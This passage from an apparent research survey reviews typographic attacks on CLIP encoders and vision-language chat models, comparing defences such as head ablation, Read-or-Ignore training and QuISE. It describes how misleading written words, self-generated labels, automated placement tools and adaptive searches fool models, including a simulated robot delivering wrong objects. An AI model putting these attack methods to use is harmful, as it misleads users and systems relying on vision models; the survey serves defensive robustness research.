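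The last step compares each head's score with those of the other heads in its layer, within the last 20% of the network. By default, the method selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above the layer's mean (a z-score cut-off of 1). In those heads, it sets α to 1, so the class token receives nothing from the patches. Selection takes less than a minute per encoder on one A100 graphics processor. The cut-off matters little near the default. In ViT-H/14, a cut-off of 0.5 selected 24 heads and gave 75.9% accuracy on RTA-100, while a cut-off of 1 selected 15 and gave 76.3%. Even a cut-off of 2, which selected only four heads, raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%.

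The figures in this table are percentages averaged over five encoders. For the ImageNet-100 attacks here, an image-editing model added words as neon signs, street signs, engraved plates and the like.

| Method | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | Attacked ImageNet-100 | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
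| Dyslexify, re-run by Liu and colleagues | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Dyslexify, as published | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – | 81.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

The new method leads on every attacked set. On RTA-100, it beats a re-run of Dyslexify by 4.7 points and Dyslexify's published figures by 3.2. The re-run computed Dyslexify's attention scores from the same small sample of images as the new method, while the published version used more data. On ViT-L/14, the published Dyslexify result is better, at 71.0% against 68.9%.

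The same group's results for Dyslexify also vary between runs. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), Dyslexify scored 59.9% on RTA-100 with ViT-g/14, against 67.0% in the group's earlier comparison. A seven-point difference for one method on one encoder makes an average lead of three or four points hard to interpret.

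### Sparse features instead of whole heads

A head may process more than written words, so some researchers have looked for a smaller unit to remove. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Theirs used a dictionary of 49,152 features to represent the 768 numbers in each token of a ViT-B/32. They compared each feature's average activation on clean and attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, selected those clearly more active on the attacked ones, and added features that pointed in similar directions. They set these 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, to zero in the last layer.

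Switching off the heads raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix scored 73%, 66% and 83% in the same tests, so neither method was clearly better. Switching off heads changes the image encoder and Defense-Prefix changes the prompt, so Joseph and colleagues could combine them. The combination reached 88% on the Materzyńska photographs but added almost nothing on the other two sets. Their undefended model's 66% on RTA-100 is well above the 47% that Azuma and Matsui measured for a ViT-B/32, so these scores are not comparable with those in earlier tables.

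In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues train a separate sparse dictionary for each head. One of their methods ranks heads by the similarity of the images that activate each feature. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, while those that activate a reading feature, such as menus, book covers and watermarks, have only text in common. This method needs no labels or added words. It averaged 69.9% on RTA-100 and 82.4% on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, so the extra training brought no consistent gain over random directions. Ranking heads by attribution, without a dictionary, also predicted the effect of muting each head about as well as the text score did.

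In CLIP, however, the choice of heads matters. The researchers switched off 20 random sets of heads from the late layers, each as large as the selected set. On attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, the average effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the encoder. Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy by between 12.8 and 23.3 points. Switching off the random sets also reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points on average.

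The follow-up also tests a gate that mutes a selected head only on images where its output is unusually large. The gate cut the average loss in clean accuracy from 1.0 point to 0.2, but lowered accuracy on RTA-100 from 69.9% to 67.7%. It is unlikely to preserve much of the model's ability to read, because legitimate text should trigger it too.

### Form or meaning

A probe that identifies the attack word among 100 possible words with 99% accuracy could be relying only on the word's shape. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) separated shape from meaning by using pairs of synonyms, which look different but mean the same, and pairs of words that look alike but differ in meaning. The models got better at telling meanings apart in the later layers, mostly because they got better at telling spellings apart. A clear separation by meaning appeared only in the final block. Wang and Ma report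 that fine-tuning this block made the model more robust to typographic attacks.

The heads also seem to respond to the visual form of text. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads by text score hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed only moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.79). This fits the idea that late heads collect letter shapes and the end of the network connects them with a concept. It would also explain why removing these heads damages reading in general, because they don't distinguish misleading labels from useful ones. In ViT-B/16, plain borders without text produced a fairly similar ranking, so some of its supposed reading heads may attend to the edges of the picture, where the researchers had put the words.

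### Why the method does little for chat models

Liu and colleagues also tried their method on the image encoders of seven LVLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the models on RIO-Bench, a question-answering test from *Read or Ignore?* (2025). Some of its questions require a model to use the text in a picture and others require it to ignore the text, and the researchers used only the second kind. These encoders often have no class token, so the researchers chose heads by their effect on the first patch token, in the top left corner. They then set those heads' output to zero for all patches.

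Average accuracy rose by 0.01 points (InternVL3.5-14B) to 1.73 points (Gemma3-4B, from 44.4% to 46.1%). In the CLIP encoders, switching off the selected heads had added 12 to 23 points on RTA-100.

The likely reason is that an LVLM's language model receives the patch tokens, so it can take the word directly from the patches where it is written. It doesn't need the word to reach the class token, which is the step the defence blocks in CLIP. Switching off a head stops it from copying the word to other patches, but does not erase the letters from the patches where they appear. Hufe and colleagues had warned that this might limit Dyslexify in models such as LLaVA. Using the corner patch as a substitute for the class token may also have led to a poor choice of heads.

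A control in the follow-up casts doubt on even the small gains. Liu and colleagues compared the selected heads with one random set of the same size from the same layers. Both gave almost the same accuracy on the easy and medium questions. On the hard ones, the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. The researchers do not claim that their selection is better than chance for LVLMs overall.

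### Attackers who know the defence

All these tests use attack words chosen without regard to the defence. Security researchers usually also try adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a particular defence. *Dyslexify* reports none, on the grounds that typographic attacks are not differentiable and so cannot be optimised directly against the method.

An attacker can search for text that fools the defended model without using gradients. They can write hundreds of words on a picture in different sizes, fonts and places, run every version through the model and keep the one that works best. Hufe and colleagues have released their defended models, so anyone can do this in private. An attacker can't follow a gradient from one word to another, because there is no small step from "mouse" to "truck", but they could use gradients to adjust a fixed word's position and colour, which vary continuously.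 *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes SceneTAP, a system that already automates this kind of planning by having a language model choose misleading text and place it where it looks natural and is most likely to deceive.

With the defence by Liu and colleagues, ViT-H/14 still gave the attack word as its answer for 14.4% of the RTA-100 photographs, each of which carries one word. As a rough calculation, if ten different words each had an independent 14.4% chance on a given object, at least one would succeed 79% of the time. The true figure would be lower, since some objects are easy to recognise whatever is written on them, but a test with one word per object can greatly understate the risk from an attacker who tries several.

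*Dyslexify* itself warns that attackers could craft images that make the reading heads pay more attention to text, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that optimising images this way isn't feasible. In their follow-up, Liu and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as an open risk. They expect their defence to cope with new words and fonts because the heads they switched off respond to letter shapes in general. But they list two plausible ways around it: heavily warped or very faint text, and text that acts through heads they left on.

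## Typographic attacks on large vision-language models

An LVLM can mention both an object and the word written on it in its answer, so it doesn't have to choose between them. In 2024, two groups tested whether typographic attacks still work on LVLMs. The models they tested are now old, but later studies use the groups' attacks and prompts.

### The first tests, in 2024

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, built TypoD, a dataset with four kinds of multiple-choice question. A model had to name an object, give its colour, count objects or use general knowledge. The researchers printed a wrong answer on each picture, such as a wrong number for a counting question.

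The first tests varied the size, opacity, colour and position of the text. Larger and more opaque text reduced accuracy more, but even letters in a 6-pixel font reduced it by 11 points, and text in every colour and position tested had some effect. The main tests used opaque white letters in a 15-pixel font.

On the smaller version of TypoD, which has 1,570 images, the attack lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 87.3% to 45.2% and that of InstructBLIP, another open LVLM, from 88.0% to 60.9%. LLaVA-1.5 did worst at naming objects, where its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 35.6%, but its accuracy on colours also fell by 30 points.

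These prompts asked for only the letter of the right option. When Cheng and colleagues told LLaVA to focus on visual aspects such as colours and shapes, its accuracy under attack rose to 57.0%. Asking it to describe the image before answering raised accuracy under attack to between 69.3% and 73.1%, depending on the wording, and asking for a second, more detailed description raised it to 74.0%. Clean accuracy also rose, to over 92%. Descriptions probably help because the language model can use them when it answers, so a description that mentions a dog makes "dog" a more likely answer. Even with the longest of these prompts, the attack lowered accuracy by 18 points.

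Adding a random wrong word to an image is a fairly weak attack. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) had models choose the text instead, in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*. In one version, LLaVA picked the wrong class most similar to the correct one. In another, GPT-4V proposed a wrong class and a sentence to make it more believable.

The pictures showed pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and dishes. The researchers wrote the text in white strips above and below each picture so that it did not cover any of the image. The model then chose between the correct class and the wrong classes that the different attacks had produced. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

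| Model | No text | Random class | Similar class | Class and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7 | 66.0 | 50.9 | 31.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 14.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 25.3 | 22.4 |

GPT-4V's accuracy fell by less than 7 points when the text added to the image was a random class name, but by 41 points when it was a class name with a description. The description had to fit the picture, since one taken from another image had almost the same effect on GPT-4V as no description. MiniGPT-4 lost little accuracy, probably because it is poor at reading text in images. Asking the models to ignore the text helped GPT-4V most and LLaVA slightly, but it made the other two models less accurate.

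### What SCAM found about encoders

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type encoders on SCAM's matched photographs. The handwritten word lowered the encoders' accuracy by 26 points on average, and the same word in a digital font lowered it by 36.

They conclude that digital text is a reliable substitute for handwriting, but this holds better for encoders than for LVLMs. Among encoders with over 90% clean accuracy, handwriting fooled the average model on 359 photographs, and digital text fooled it on 341 of those (95%). Handwriting fooled the average LVLM on 325 photographs, and digital text fooled it on only 201 of those (62%). Digital text is therefore a good way to estimate an LVLM's overall accuracy, but not to predict which photographs will fool it.

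Training data made a large difference. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 39.7% on the handwritten photographs, while models of the same design that the OpenCLIP team had trained on other datasets scored between 68.4% and 91.8%. Several of the best used CommonPool, a collection of images and captions from the web. Training on unfiltered CommonPool gave 88.7%, but training only on the pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model rated as good matches gave 71.2%. That CLIP model probably gives high ratings to pictures that contain words from their captions, so filtering would leave a larger share of examples in which reading the text helps a model match the image to its caption.

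Some of the robust encoders may be bad at reading. The model labels indicate that the CommonPool versions of ViT-B/16 processed about 1 billion training examples, while a version trained on LAION-2B, which scored 69.2%, processed 34 billion. A ViT-B/32 from a smaller CommonPool training run lost less than half a point under attack, but recognised only 74.7% of the objects in the clean photographs. These results fit the finding by Park and colleagues that the ability to read appears late in training.

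Encoders that cut the image into smaller patches were generally easier to fool, which may be because smaller patches preserve more of the detail in handwriting. Of the models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 scored 74.7% and ViT-B/16 scored 69.2%. Of the four with 14-pixel patches, the largest scored 70.9% and the other three scored about 62% or 63%. Only the two ViT-B models are the same size, so the other comparisons don't isolate the effect of patch size. Accuracy also fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture. The number of parameters in the encoder had no clear effect.

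### From encoders to chat models

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested LVLMs on these photographs. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Note without writing | Handwritten word | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 2.7 |

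The three LLaVA models use the same image encoder, so the difference between them must come mainly from the language model and its training. Size may not be the only cause, because the 34B model uses a language model from a different family. Google's Gemma 3 doesn't improve steadily with size either, as the 4B, 12B and 27B versions scored 58.1%, 52.0% and 81.7%.

SCAM has since become too easy for some models, and a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can resist a well-chosen word. In tests from *QuISE*, GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.1% on SCAM's photographs of handwritten words but 54.8% on the self-generated attacks from Qraitem and colleagues. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, scored 89.7% and 17.1%. The attack isn't responsible for every error in the second test, because that test involves telling apart similar breeds or car models, which is harder than telling a clock from a taxi.

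There appear to be no published SCAM results for models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026), which added misleading on-screen text to videos and tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On questions about visible objects, the models gave the attacker's answer in 1.5% to 5.8% of cases. On WorldSense, a harder test of reasoning about video and sound, they did so in 41% to 57% of cases, compared with 10% to 15% without an attack.

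Models have more reason to rely on a hint on WorldSense, because without an attack they answered only 60% to 69% of its questions correctly, compared with about 97% of the object questions. The wording of the attack may also matter. In Chen and Ghadiyaram's spoken attacks, the voice named a wrong object in the object test but stated a wrong answer option on WorldSense. The models from 2026 therefore resist simple false labels well, but not false statements about the answer to a hard question. Text in an image can also contain instructions for the model, which is a related security problem.

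### The encoder or the prompt

Westerhoff and colleagues attribute much of the weakness in LVLMs to their image encoders. The encoder in the LLaVA models scores 33.9% on SCAM on its own, one of the worst results among the 99 tested. Cheng and colleagues argue that the encoder preserves information about both the object and the word, and that the text supplied with the image determines which one the model uses.

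Their evidence includes an experiment on CLIP itself, using 500 ImageNet pictures with wrong class names written on them. They first offered CLIP two descriptions, such as "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog", then added two longer ones: a cat with the word "dog" written on it, and a dog with the word "dog" written on it. They report that offering all four options brought gains of 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. Both of the longer descriptions mention the writing, so it should favour them about equally, and the choice between them should depend on the object. Like the results for Defense-Prefix, this shows that information about the object often survives in the image vector, but it isn't a practical defence because the user must know the attack word in advance.

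Westerhoff and colleagues tested their explanation by training a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a different encoder. Used alone, the new encoder lost 25 points on SCAM, while the original lost 65. This robustness did not carry over to the new LLaVA. Its accuracy fell by 44.2 points under attack, from 89.7% to 45.5%, while the original LLaVA's fell by 42.5 points, from 97.2% to 54.7%. The new version did about a point better on the PAINT photographs and about a point worse on RTA-100.

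This result counts against the encoder explanation, but not decisively. The experiment used one small language model and two encoders, without tuning the training settings for the new encoder. The new LLaVA was also worse on general tests. In addition, SCAM measures an encoder by its final image vector, and a word could be absent from that vector but still reach LLaVA's language model through the patch tokens.

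A training experiment in *Read or Ignore?* gives stronger evidence. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues trained LVLMs on attacked images with correct answers, updating either the image encoder or the language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on attacked object questions started at 65.9%, fell to 62.3% when they trained only the encoder, and rose to 98.5% when they trained only the language model. To reach that score, the language model must have already been getting enough information about the objects from the unchanged encoder.

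Cheng and colleagues therefore seem to be right that the encoder usually preserves information about the object, at least in these models. But the prompt has less influence than their account suggests. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to their SCAM prompt, and it made almost no difference. That prompt let the model answer only with a letter, whereas the more successful prompts from 2024 had it describe the picture first. Even the description prompts recovered much less accuracy than training the language model did.

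### Reading and ignoring text in the same scene

Vision-language models need to ignore misleading text, because a wrong name can lead to a wrong action, but they must still read useful text such as speed limits and medicine labels. *Not What You Asked For* tested typographic attacks on a simulated household robot. Stickers with the name of the requested object fooled the robot in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and it sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot's original detector wasn't vulnerable, so the researchers added CLIP to its vision system for the test.

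RIO-Bench, a test by Waseda and colleagues, measures how well models answer questions about objects and about text in the same scenes. It uses photographs from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in pictures, and adds questions about the objects in them. Each image appears with and without an attack word, and with a question about either the objects or the text, which gives four conditions.

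For object questions, the attack word named one of the wrong options. Words closer in meaning to the right answer lowered accuracy more. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 71.5% with the least similar words and 58.0% with the most similar. For questions about text, the researchers had a language model write a plausible wrong answer and placed it away from the text that the attacked model needed to read.

The table shows results, in percentages, for three defences on two models. "Describe first" uses the kind of prompt that Cheng and colleagues proposed. "Ignore text" trains the model only on attacked object questions. "Read or ignore", which Waseda and colleagues propose, trains it on equal numbers of attacked object questions and attacked text questions.

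| Model and defence | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no defence | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| Describe first | 86.1 | 71.4 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Ignore text | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| Read or ignore | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no defence | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Describe first | 96.6 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
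| Ignore text | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Read or ignore | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Training on object questions alone almost eliminated the attack but made the models worse at reading text, especially LLaVA. In the 13B version of LLaVA, accuracy on clean text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. The defence would have looked nearly perfect in a test with only object questions. Having the models describe the image first was much less effective here than in the 2024 study, and it hurt reading in both models. Training on both kinds of question gave almost the same protection with little or no loss in reading.

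Waseda and colleagues conclude that their model learned to decide from the question whether to use text. A simpler explanation is that it learned to recognise digitally added text and reject it, which could work well because the added word is wrong in both kinds of training example. The scores fit this explanation. With the most similar attack words, the trained Qwen2.5-VL answered 99.2% of object questions correctly, compared with 98.0% on clean images, perhaps because the attack word helped it rule out an option. Adding correct labels to some of the training and test images would help distinguish the two explanations.

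Another approach is to train the image encoder to take a written instruction along with the image, as Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) did in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*. Given an image of an apple labelled "iPod", their encoder attends to the apple when the instruction is about the fruit and to the label when it is about the text. They show this with examples but don't measure accuracy on a set of typographic attacks.

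### Replacing the text in the image

Users who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't retrain it. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang) offers them a defence that edits the image and checks whether the answer changes.

Its design is based on an experiment on 600 attacked images. Blurring the attack word, rotating it or changing its appearance in other ways raised average accuracy from 57.1% to only 64.6%. Removing the word or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images. In a further test, replacement words worked best when they had nothing to do with the question or the picture.

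For each image and question, the method works as follows:

1. The LVLM lists the text it can see, and a separate text-recognition program locates it.
2. The LVLM selects the pieces of text that might affect its answer. If there are none, it keeps its original answer.
3. For each selected piece, the method chooses two unrelated replacement words from a fixed list, and the LVLM checks that they are irrelevant to the question and the image.
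4. An image editor makes two new pictures, each with a different set of replacements.
5. The LVLM answers the question for both pictures. If the two answers match, that answer replaces the original one. Otherwise, the original answer stands.

Suppose a mug has a "camera" label and the replacement words are "theory" and "method". If the question is what the object is, the model should answer "mug" with both replacements, and the method uses that answer. If the question is what the label says, the two answers should differ, and the method keeps the original answer, "camera".

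The researchers tested the method on four LVLMs, using SCAM, the self-generated attacks and SceneTAP. It corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks, and introduced errors in 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite them. Prompting the models to look for suspicious text before answering corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors and introduced errors in 2.3% to 13.0% of the right answers.

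The researchers measured damage to ordinary reading separately from the harm rate. On clean images with questions about text, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score. Using one edited picture without the comparison would have kept only 40%, but a loss of one-fifth is still large for an assistant that reads signs or documents. The two edited pictures can probably lead to the same wrong answer, for example if the model reads another sign in both. Requiring three matching answers preserved 83% of the reading score but corrected slightly fewer attacks. The method also needs several extra calls to the model whenever it edits an image, which adds cost and delay.
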